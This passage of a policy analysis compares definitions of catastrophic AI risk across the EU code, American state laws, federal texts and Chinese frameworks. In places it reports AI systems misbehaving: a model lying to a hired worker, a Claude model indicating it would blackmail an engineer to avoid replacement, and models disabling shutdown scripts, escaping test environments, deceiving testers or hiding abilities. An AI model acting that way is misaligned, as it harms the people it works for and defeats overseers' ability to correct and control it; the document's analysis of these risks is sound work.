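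The campaigners answered that only one of the company frameworks cited by the chairs made a serious attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Following company practice would therefore carry its gaps into the law. They also argued that how developers train and fine-tune a model affects rights, and that the Act gives model providers duties regardless of what other businesses must do. Both points are sound. A bank that buys access to a model can test its own loan decisions, but it usually can't retrain the model.

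When Meyer asked about the negotiators' letter, Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs, said the drafters looked forward to engaging with everyone on the final version, but she did not defend the change. The chairs returned to the legal argument in their July statement on the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter. They called specificity to the most advanced capabilities "the core component" of the definition of systemic risk, and asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to such risks.

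The negotiators overstated their case, because the third draft said companies "shall additionally select" other systemic risks that they could reasonably foresee, provided these were specific to high-impact capabilities. Their alarm was still understandable, because the drafters themselves described the same risks as ones "that providers may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

The legal arguments are more evenly balanced. The words "specific to" support the chairs, but the same sentence of the Act also mentions fundamental rights, and Recital 110 mentions bias and discrimination, which supports the negotiators. The most natural way to reconcile these passages is to count harm to fundamental rights as a systemic risk when advanced capabilities create it or make it much worse. Mass surveillance by a model that can follow millions of conversations would qualify fairly easily. Biased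 screening of job applications would be less likely to qualify, since far weaker systems already do that.

### What the final text restored

The final text comes close to this compromise. Discrimination did not return to the compulsory list, but the text sets out an explicit process for finding other risks. Non-discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material are among the examples companies "will draw upon" in that process. The drafters added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the sources of risk, and added reach to the contributing characteristics. They also put democratic processes and fundamental rights back into the definition of manipulation, and removed the condition that significant large-scale harm must be likely.

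According to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, Benifei and Michael McNamara, another member of the European Parliament, welcomed the result as a "compromise" and a first level of protection, but worried about how it would work in practice. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, argued in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, that the compulsory risks would shut out smaller developers and researchers. It wanted companies to concentrate on more immediate concerns. The final list kept all four risks it had objected to.

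### Signatures and enforcement

Companies can sign the code's three chapters separately. In the summer of 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of them. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which commits it to addressing the four risks, and Meta declined to sign. Meta's April 2026 framework has no category for manipulation, and because Meta is outside the code, it has no commitment to add one. Meta would still have to satisfy the Commission under Article 55 if its models posed that risk.

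The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines, which the Act caps at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

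In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant mainly to delay the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. In July 2026 the Commission's guidance on the code still gave the original August date for enforcement against providers of general-purpose models.

The list of four risks can change. The AI Office has to review the code at least every two years, and the chairs also recommended a procedure for emergency updates in very rare cases. During the drafting, they had raised the possibility of moving parts of the list into AI Office guidelines, because systemic risk should mean the same thing for every provider. That would have applied the drafters' view of which risks matter even to companies that never signed the code.

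## Catastrophic risk in American state laws and federal bills

Under the EU code, companies decide how much harm counts as "significant", but California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with fixed thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. New York and Illinois have since adopted the definition almost word for word. It covers less than the headings of the standard list suggest, especially for cyber attacks. An attack probably falls outside the definition if a criminal directs it himself and uses a model as a tool.

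### The definition as a formula

The definition, which AGORA reproduces with the rest of SB 53, is one long sentence followed by exclusions. Written as a formula, it makes a risk catastrophic if:

F and C and (P > 50 or D > $1 billion) and S and (W or U or E), and not X

The letters stand for these conditions:

- F: the risk is foreseeable and material.
- C: the developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the harm.
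- P and D: P is the number of people killed or seriously injured, and D is the damage to property or loss of it.
- S: the harm arises from a single incident.
- W, U and E: in that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a weapon (W), carries out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised (U), or evades control (E).
- X: an exclusion applies.

A danger that fails any one of these tests is outside the law, however serious it is in other respects.

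The definition is about risk, so it can be met before anyone is hurt. But the statute gives no figure for how likely the harm must be, so one company might treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mass poisoning as material while another might not. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that the bill's definition lacked "clear and objective thresholds", according to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025). The complaint is fair about probability, but the bill already gave numbers for the size of the harm.

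The developer's contribution can come from developing, storing, using or deploying the model. The definition therefore covers a model that the company has never released, including one whose stored weights could be stolen. The contribution must be material, but the model need not be the main cause. A model's advice could count as a material contribution to a nerve agent attack even though the attackers would also need chemicals, equipment and somewhere to work.

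The law counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 10 deaths and 41 serious injuries are enough. It doesn't combine harm to people with harm to property, so an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither threshold. Property can be intangible, so the law probably covers losses such as destroyed records and stolen designs.

The single-incident condition excludes harm that builds up. Suppose an AI agent running on its own steals $10,000 from each of 200,000 people over a year, for a total of $2 billion. The developer could argue that these are 200,000 incidents, each far below the threshold. That argument would have been much harder under the July 2025 draft, which covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

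### The three kinds of conduct

The weapons clause applies only when a model provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. "Expert-level" describes the help, not the recipient, so a model could qualify by diagnosing a failed experiment as a specialist would, whether the user is a student or a professor. Unlike Executive Order 14110, the clause doesn't mention acquiring a weapon, so it doesn't clearly cover help with buying a stolen canister of nerve agent unless the model also helps someone release it.

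The clause on unsupervised conduct covers cyberattacks and the crimes of murder, assault, extortion and theft. All of these count only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This is the most important limit in the definition, and it is easy to miss in a summary that lists "cyberattacks" as one of California's categories.

Suppose a gang wants to shut down a regional power grid in January. Its members could use a model to find flaws in the control software and write the attack code, then choose the targets and launch the attack themselves. Or they could give an AI agent the goal and leave it alone for a week. The clause covers the agent's attack fairly well but not the one the gang runs itself, although the model may have supplied the same skill and just as many people may freeze. The statute doesn't require the oversight to be well-intentioned,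 so a criminal's close supervision seems to exclude an attack from the definition.

Most developers' safety frameworks assess cyber offence largely by how much a model helps human attackers. California's clause leaves out most of that help. One defence of this limit is that criminal law already deals with human hackers, while it is less clear who is responsible for what an unsupervised agent does. But criminal law also deals with people who build biological weapons, and the definition still covers a model that helps them.

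To apply the list of crimes, a developer must ask whether the model's conduct would be murder or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human", but those crimes depend partly on what the offender intended. If an agent managing a chemical plant disables an alarm and sixty workers die, a human who did the same might be guilty of murder, a lesser crime or nothing, depending on their state of mind. The statute doesn't specify which state of mind a developer should assume.

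Evading control is the broadest of the three kinds of conduct, because the model need not commit a crime and need only escape the control of either its developer or its user. The harm thresholds still apply. A model that copied itself to a rented server and then did nothing would have evaded control without causing a catastrophe, but the developer would have to consider whether such an escape could foreseeably lead to more than 50 casualties. The wording also requires the model itself to evade control, so it's doubtful that the theft of its weights would count, even though the developer would have lost control of the model.

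### What the definition excludes

The first exclusion covers information that the public could get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. It is a partial test of uplift. A recipe available in a library book is excluded, but advice that combines forty scattered papers into one working procedure probably isn't, because nobody has published it in that form.

That last condition stops a developer from escaping the law by pointing to a rival's chatbot that gives the same dangerous answer. The fixed baseline years in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks serve the same purpose.

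The second exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, so a military operation that used a frontier model lawfully would not count, regardless of the death toll. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure a developer whose model did only a minor task, such as drafting emails, in a system that failed for other reasons.

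A separate rule excludes falls in share value from the $1 billion threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed this in its September analysis among the exemptions that legislators added late. If an escaped model spread a false rumour that cut a bank's market value by $5 billion, that loss would not meet the threshold.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Most of the definition comes from an earlier bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. He introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, three months after Executive Order 14110. The original text, in the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), is built around "hazardous capability". A model had one if it could be used to enable any of four harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without such a model:

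- the creation or use of a CBRN weapon that causes mass casualties;
- at least $500 million in damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million in damage by a model that autonomously does things that would be crimes for a human;
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

This was an explicit test of uplift. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts modified the model to bring it out. A developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities before training had to take precautions, including maintaining the ability to shut the model down completely.

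By the time the bill reached the governor, its drafters had replaced hazardous capabilities with "critical harms" that a model caused or "materially enabled". AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) shows that they kept the $500 million figure and extended "mass casualties" to the cyber and autonomous-crime entries, but never said how many casualties were "mass". The cyber entry covered attacks by the model and attacks for which it gave "precise instructions", so it would have covered a gang that used such instructions to attack the power grid. The drafters also kept the entry for other grave harms, which left the list open.

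SB 1047 would have attached heavier duties to this list than any American state has since enacted. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected to rules that were not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. In his complaint, as the Assembly committee quotes it, he did not dispute Wiener's choice of dangers.

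Wiener started again in January 2025 with SB 53. At first the bill only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, but it already included a list of risks because it had to define which dangers employees could report. In AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), a "critical risk" is one that will kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, by any of four routes. The drafters had closed the list by dropping the open-ended entry, doubled the financial threshold, and made evading control a separate route.

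| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Cyberattacks | Unsupervised crimes | Evading control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as introduced, February 2024 | "mass casualties", for weapons only | at least $500 million | on critical infrastructure | any in the Penal Code | not listed |
| SB 1047 as vetoed, September 2024 | "mass casualties" | at least $500 million | on critical infrastructure, by the model or on its precise instructions | those requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | not listed |
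| SB 53, March 2025 | more than 100 | more than $1 billion | any | those requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | listed |
| SB 53, July 2025 | more than 100 | more than $1 billion | conducting or assisting one | extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies | listed |
| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | only without meaningful human oversight | murder, assault, extortion and theft | listed |

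SB 53 grew into a general transparency law after the governor's working group published its report in June. In his statement in the legislative analysis, Wiener quotes that report on "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". The very similar phrase in the bill's findings therefore almost certainly came from the international scientists' report through the working group.

Legislators made the largest changes to the definition between mid-July and 5 September. They lowered the threshold for people harmed from 100 to 50, which widened the law, but almost every other change narrowed it. They removed "assist in a cyberattack", replaced "serious or violent felony" with murder and assault, and no longer counted a scheme or course of conduct. The Assembly committee said that legislators narrowed the bill to address opposition concerns. Its list of changes included "narrowing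 and refining various definitions", dropping independent audits, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The lower threshold matters less than it appears to, because an attack that could kill 51 people could often kill 101, and nobody can forecast casualties precisely enough before a model's release to tell the two apart. The changes to the cyber clause matter much more, because they exclude a whole way of causing harm, however many people die.

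### What happened to loss of control

SB 1047 did not include evading control in its list of harms, but it addressed the danger directly. Before training a model, a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the model and any copies the developer controlled. The developer also had to describe the conditions for a shutdown. Developers had to report the escape of a model's weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

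SB 53 names the danger but drops the shutdown requirement. In July 2025 the Assembly committee proposed a weaker replacement that would have made developers disclose whether they could still shut down a model in an emergency. That proposal was in the bill on 2 September, but it is not among the enacted law's disclosure requirements. Companies must instead explain how they manage catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

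The evasion of human control remained a category despite opposition from Chamber of Progress, which called it a "highly abstract" risk and warned that companies could face investigation over what a model might enable instead of what it had done. In its September analysis, the Assembly committee relied on laboratory evidence. GPT-4 had told a worker it was trying to hire that it had impaired vision, so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to block bots. A Claude model had indicated that it would blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. The committee acknowledged that experts disagree considerably about how great the danger is, partly because the evidence is limited. The evidence supports asking companies to look for this behaviour, but it only weakly supports any estimate of how likely the behaviour is to kill more than 50 people.

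Legislators also changed which losses of control a company must report. The July bill covered those that caused death, injury or financial damage, but the enacted version covers only those that cause death or bodily injury, although a single injury is enough. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring is still reportable even if no one is injured, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* slightly overstates the injury requirement when it says that three of the four types of reportable incident require someone to have already been injured or killed. One of those three covers any harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which could be purely harm to property.

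### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed a definition in June 2025, three months before California finished its own. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) used the term "critical harm", as SB 1047 had, but limited it to harm caused in one of two ways: the creation or use of a CBRN weapon, or conduct by a model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be one of a wide range of crimes if a human did it. The act did not list cyberattacks separately.

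| | New York as passed, June 2025 | California, New York as amended, and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 or more | more than 50 |
| Damage | at least $1 billion | more than $1 billion |
| Weapons | creation or use | expert-level help with creation or release |
| Unsupervised crimes | any requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | murder, assault, extortion and theft |
| Cyberattacks | only as an unsupervised crime | unsupervised attacks |
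| Evading control | a subject for testing | one of three kinds of conduct |
| Main duty | do not deploy a model that creates an unreasonable risk | publish and follow a framework for managing the risk |

New York's definition dealt with misuse of a model by other people in more detail than California's, which requires only a material contribution. Harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. This resembles how courts decide whether a company is responsible for what a customer does with its product.

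Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, negotiated a compromise that used much of California's text but kept several provisions of his own.

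He did not keep the definition. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), repealed the 2025 article and adopted California's definition, with the same thresholds, kinds of conduct and exclusions. The drafters also copied some of California's findings, including the opening claim that the state "is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation", which they applied to New York. New York's findings also list wildfire forecasting as a benefit of AI, as SB 1047 did in 2024. The drafters left out California's sentence about malicious uses, malfunctions, hacking and biological attacks, so New York's findings refer only to "catastrophic risks" in general.

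The amendment weakened New York's law in some ways and strengthened it in others. It removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and most of the list of crimes. But it also cut the casualty threshold by about half and made evading control a catastrophic risk in its own right. The 2025 version had treated evading control as something for developers to test for, because it might make one of the two listed harms more likely.

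New York also gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The department could use this power to clarify vague terms in the definition, and two states could then interpret the same wording differently.

### Illinois and other states

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's text of the law repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk from "a foreseeable and material risk" to the end of the exclusions, except for differences in number style, capitalization and punctuation, and an "or" that joins the items in each list. It also has the same four types of critical safety incident.

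From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the company has substantially complied. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither California nor New York has anything similar. An earlier version of California's SB 53 required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement.

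An audit could make the shared definition more effective by checking whether a company set the required thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and whether it followed them. But the auditor can't add a danger to the definition. A company that ignored the risk of its model helping human hackers could still receive a clean report, because the law doesn't require it to assess that risk.

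Illinois also requires companies to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make developers' claims easier to compare. Its duty to publish a safety framework begins in 2028, a year after the rest of the act takes effect.

Some state bills do not use California's formula. Another Illinois proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines critical harm as death or serious injury for 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, which is close to New York's abandoned version. A Louisiana bill covers at least four kinds of conduct. It includes evading control only where the model shows "autonomous pursuit of objectives" that conflict with its instructions or safety protocols. That would probably exclude a model that kept running because of a simple fault in its off switch. California's wording might cover the same event, if a model can evade control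 without trying to. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have also proposed frontier AI bills.

The definition may be easier to change in New York and Illinois than in California. California's yearly review covers only which models and companies the law applies to. Agencies in New York (from 2028) and Illinois (from 2029) must publish yearly reports, which can recommend updates to any part of their states' acts. If either legislature accepted a change to the list, the three definitions would no longer match.

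### The federal texts

While states were adding loss of control to their definitions, the federal government was dropping it from its own. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, says that the most powerful systems may pose new national security risks in areas such as cyberattacks and weapons, and it adds explosives to the four CBRN categories. It asks the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models for these risks. The plan supports research on controlling AI systems but doesn't list loss of control alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, is narrower still, because whether a model falls under the order's voluntary review depends only on the model's cyber capabilities.

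The federal focus on cyber capability covers much of what California's definition leaves out. A model that is extremely good at finding software flaws for a human attacker may pose no catastrophic risk under SB 53, but the June order is meant to identify such models. A model that tends to escape its developer's control but is mediocre at hacking may pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53, though the order is not meant to identify it. But the order's review is voluntary, so a developer could decline it and still comply with the law in all three states.

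Federal proposals include the draft Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a Senate draft from September 2026 and House plans from November 2026. A federal statute could override the state definitions altogether. If Congress left them in place, existing provisions in the state laws would determine how far a company could rely on federal rules.

California's Office of Emergency Services may approve a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident-reporting rules. The federal text must have reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to the state's and be intended to "assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk". A company that followed the federal text instead would still have to publish a safety framework for California. New York has much the same provision.

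Illinois offers a larger exemption on stricter terms. A company could satisfy the whole act by following an approved federal text, but only if that text also required independent audits substantially equivalent to the state's. The June order's voluntary review would not qualify in any of the three states unless officials added standards for reporting incidents. Even then, a federal rule limited to cyber capability might fail the purpose test, because the states' definitions of catastrophic risk also include weapons and evading control.

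## Chinese frameworks and their wider list

China's national framework for AI risk covers all four categories of the standard list but gives them no special priority. In the first version, they account for four or five of the 26 entries, alongside badly labelled training data, information leaks and foreign export controls. The framework is only guidance, and China's binding AI rules mostly govern what AI systems are allowed to say.

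### Who writes the lists and which rules bind

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, publishes the framework. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, the committee works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. A new version of the framework has come out every September since 2024, during a national week of cybersecurity events.

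According to the official notice translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, CNCERT/CC, the national emergency-response centre for computer security, organised the work on version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. Its acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei. For version 3.0, TC260 brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

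None of the three versions is law. But Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called version 3.0 a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Developers who ignore it therefore take some risk, even though nobody can fine them for doing so.

The binding rules are narrower. The Cyberspace Administration's 2023 measures on generative AI services require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the state. Sheehan and Singer describe control over politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and effects on workers as secondary concerns. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks but does not specify any. Geopolitechs argues that the Cyberspace Administration has not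 rushed to issue more binding rules and keeps its influence through the yearly framework instead.

In China, guidance can quickly turn into standards. Four months after version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to implement it. The first of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October 2025.

### The 26 risks in version 1.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from using it.

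| Group | Subject | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | Poor explainability; bias; weak robustness; theft and tampering; false output; adversarial attacks |
| Inherent | Data | Illegal collection; improper or poisoned training data; poor labelling; leaks |
| Inherent | AI systems | Defects and backdoors; insecure computing infrastructure; supply-chain disruption |
| Application | Cyberspace | Harmful content; confusing or misleading users; leaks through careless use; cyberattacks; flaws passed on when models are reused |
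| Application | Real world | Economic and social security; crime; misuse of dual-use items and technologies |
| Application | Cognitive | "Information cocoons"; cognitive warfare |
| Application | Ethical | Discrimination and a widening "intelligence divide"; disruption of the social order; AI becoming uncontrollable |

Weapons come under dual-use items, meaning goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The closest listed risk to manipulation is cognitive warfare. Loss of control is the last of the ethical risks and gets one sentence, about the possibility that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. Version 1.0 offers little to prevent this. Its two countermeasures for ethical risks are to filter out discrimination and to have emergency controls for AI in key sectors.

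The entry on dual-use items closely resembles the definition of a dual-use foundation model in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued just over ten months earlier.

| Subject | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Version 1.0, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What is at risk | "security, national economic security, national public health or safety" | "national security, economic security, and public health security" |
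| Weapons | "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons | "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, and use" missiles and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons |
| Cyber | "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation against a wide range of potential targets" | "a wide range of potential targets", through "automatic vulnerability discovering and exploiting" |

The items also appear in the same sequence. The Chinese drafters almost certainly worked from the order's definition or a text based on it. A translator could have borrowed the American phrases for the English edition alone, but that would not explain the matching subjects and sequence.

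The one substitution was missiles for radiological weapons. Officials who control exports of sensitive technology often group nuclear, biological and chemical weapons with the missiles that carry them, and "dual-use items and technologies" is an export-control phrase. The drafters probably adapted an American sentence to match a category their own government already used.

### What version 2.0 added

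Version 1.0 already covered weapons and loss of control, although some accounts present them as new in version 2.0, from September 2025. The 2025 drafters expanded both subjects and added a third group, "derivative" risks, for the wider effects of AI on society and the environment.

The new group includes job losses, pressure on energy and other resources, and harm to education and innovation, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European standards project in China. The change is clearest for work, where version 1.0 mentioned changing "views on employment, fertility, and education" and version 2.0 warns of "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor", as Sheehan and Singer quote it. The drafters also worried that people would become emotionally dependent on AI systems that behave like humans, and that students and researchers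 would lose the ability to work independently.

The framework covers open models for the first time in any detail. It warns that publishing a model's weights makes it easier for criminals to train "malicious models" and lets a flaw in one popular model spread to everything built on it. Its only proposed remedy is to assess such flaws more thoroughly, which Sheehan and Singer fairly call unsatisfying.

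The weapons entry now explains how the harm could occur. Developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include the basic science behind weapons. Extremists could then get this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it writes an answer. One countermeasure is to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data, which Version 1.0 had already recommended in nearly the same words.

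Version 2.0 has more on loss of human control. It recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, and its new appendix on trustworthy AI says humans should keep the final decision at critical stages. It also adds a principle on preventing loss of control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, said in a commentary reported by China Daily that the principle guards against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. This language is much stronger than anything in the American state laws, but the principle does not create duties as those laws do.

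### How the grading works

Version 2.0 also has five risk levels, which SESEC gives as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. An assessor chooses the level based on what the AI is used for, how capable it is, and how widely people use it. Higher levels come with stricter measures.

Two systems built on the same model can get very different grades. One that balances a province's electricity supply without waiting for an operator's approval should get a much higher grade than one that drafts replies to complaints at a single furniture shop, because a mistake would matter more and reach more people. The framework lets each sector's regulators adapt the scheme, so two regulators might grade similar systems differently. Ten days after publication, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard.

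This approach suits accidents and failures better than the standard list. If someone can access a model's knowledge of virology, that knowledge is equally dangerous whether the model answers a shop's email or runs a power grid. Only the capability factor would reflect whether a model has that knowledge, and the other two factors might lower the grade. The EU code and most company frameworks test the model first and consider its uses afterwards.

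In 2024, China's TC260 made a proposal closer to the Western approach. It recommended registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", but gave no number for the threshold.

### Three meanings of "loss of control"

Version 2.0 lists "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons" as a risk. This refers to dangerous knowledge spreading to people who should not have it, which the EU code would classify as a CBRN risk. An English-speaking reader might instead group it with AI that escapes its operators.

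The confusion starts with the Chinese word *shikong*. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the word in Chinese writing on AI. In general use, it can mean that a person or machine stops behaving according to rules or human wishes, or that people lose the ability to manage something. The second sense can apply to knowledge, which has no behaviour of its own, so the phrase sounds less odd in Chinese than in English.

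Version 1.0 uses "loss of control" in a third way, listing it among the faults that careless use or an outside attack could cause in a bank, a power company or a self-driving car. Its entry on AI seizing power has the heading "AI becoming uncontrollable", so anyone who searched the English text for "loss of control" would find the entry on faults but miss this one.

Neither version includes radiological weapons in its list of weapons. Sheehan and Singer use the abbreviation CBRN when they discuss version 2.0, but the wording they quote does not mention radiological weapons. California's definition and the EU code both do. The gap would matter if someone used a model to plan a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Under the Chinese wording, an official would have to interpret "nuclear" broadly enough to cover it, or treat it as ordinary terrorism.

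### Version 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, says it was revised because AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It names automated cyber attacks as a new kind of risk and warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, perhaps beyond what people can predict or control. It also calls for research into shared international rules on "catastrophic risks".

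The biggest change is where the framework places AI that defies its users. The 2024 version listed this as a future risk, among the ethical questions. The new version also lists it in the opening section on inherent risks, as an existing weakness of models. A model may break rules to finish a job, take permissions it wasn't given, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives reported examples, including models that disabled a shutdown script and models that broke out of a test environment into real external systems. The more distant risk that AI escapes human control altogether remains in the derivative group.

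Cyber attacks now have their own section. It covers people who launch complex attacks by giving a model instructions in ordinary language, and agents that start an attack by themselves while pursuing a legitimate task. California's definition includes the second case, which most company thresholds handle less directly. The section also covers the risk that security systems built on fixed rules will stop working against attackers that adapt.

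Two other new sections cover agents and "embodied" AI, such as robots and vehicles. The embodied AI section includes injuries, emotional dependence and groups of machines that fail together. In the CCTV News interview, Wen said both topics received attention because an agent's online actions can now cause harm in the physical world.

The drafters see safety weaknesses in both open and closed models. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, and its developer cannot repair every copy. A closed model's safeguards follow rules that outsiders cannot inspect, which Western lists seldom count as a weakness. China's leading developers publish many of their models' weights, which may have influenced the drafters' view, but the point about inspection is reasonable.

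Testing lags behind the framework's goals. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre, said in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacked regular professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. Li Yangchun, of the Academy of Cyberspace Studies, said an assessment system was already in place, combining company self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators.

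The framework also has a diplomatic use. The day after its release, a journalist asked the foreign ministry how China assessed the risk that AI could help make biological weapons. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, pointed to the new framework and to the need for worldwide rules, according to Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026). He did not specifically assess the biological weapons risk.

### The Shanghai framework

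The Chinese document closest to the standard list comes from a laboratory. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 a year later. (This second version shares its number with TC260's 2025 framework but is a separate document.)

Its thresholds work much like those of the American companies. "Red lines" mark outcomes that the developer must not accept, and "yellow lines" give early warning that it should strengthen its safeguards. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), version 2.0 sets red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The EU code's four risks are nearly the same, but they include the full CBRN category rather than only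 biology. Version 2.0 has no separate red line for information content, the main concern of the binding rules.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the laboratory's tests of models against the framework in seven areas. Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests. No model crossed a red line. None reached the yellow line for cyber offence or for AI research without human control, and only some reasoning models reached it for self-replication or strategic deception. Most models passed the yellow line for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out that most had also passed it for biological and chemical weapons.

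The clearest warning therefore came from persuasion, a category that American state laws leave out. This is partly because persuasion is easier to measure. Testers can count how many people change their minds after a conversation, but they can't ethically test whether a novice with a chatbot would succeed in making a weapon. The yellow lines are also harder to cross in some areas than in others, so a yellow result for persuasion doesn't show that it is the greater danger.

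The cyber result is out of date because it predates Anthropic's Mythos. The laboratory's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added 17 harder scenarios to its test of autonomous attacks and introduced a method in which one team of AI systems attacks software and another repairs it. The update concentrated on cyber offence, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but not on biological or chemical weapons.

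In November 2026 Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, which publishes its models' weights, adapted the framework for open models. Tse and colleagues argue that warning thresholds should be lower for these models because the developer cannot monitor users, withdraw the model or require users to install a fix. They expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, since running and modifying them takes a lot of computing power and skill. They also note that users can remove any watermark, which makes it cheaper to run a manipulation campaign without being caught.

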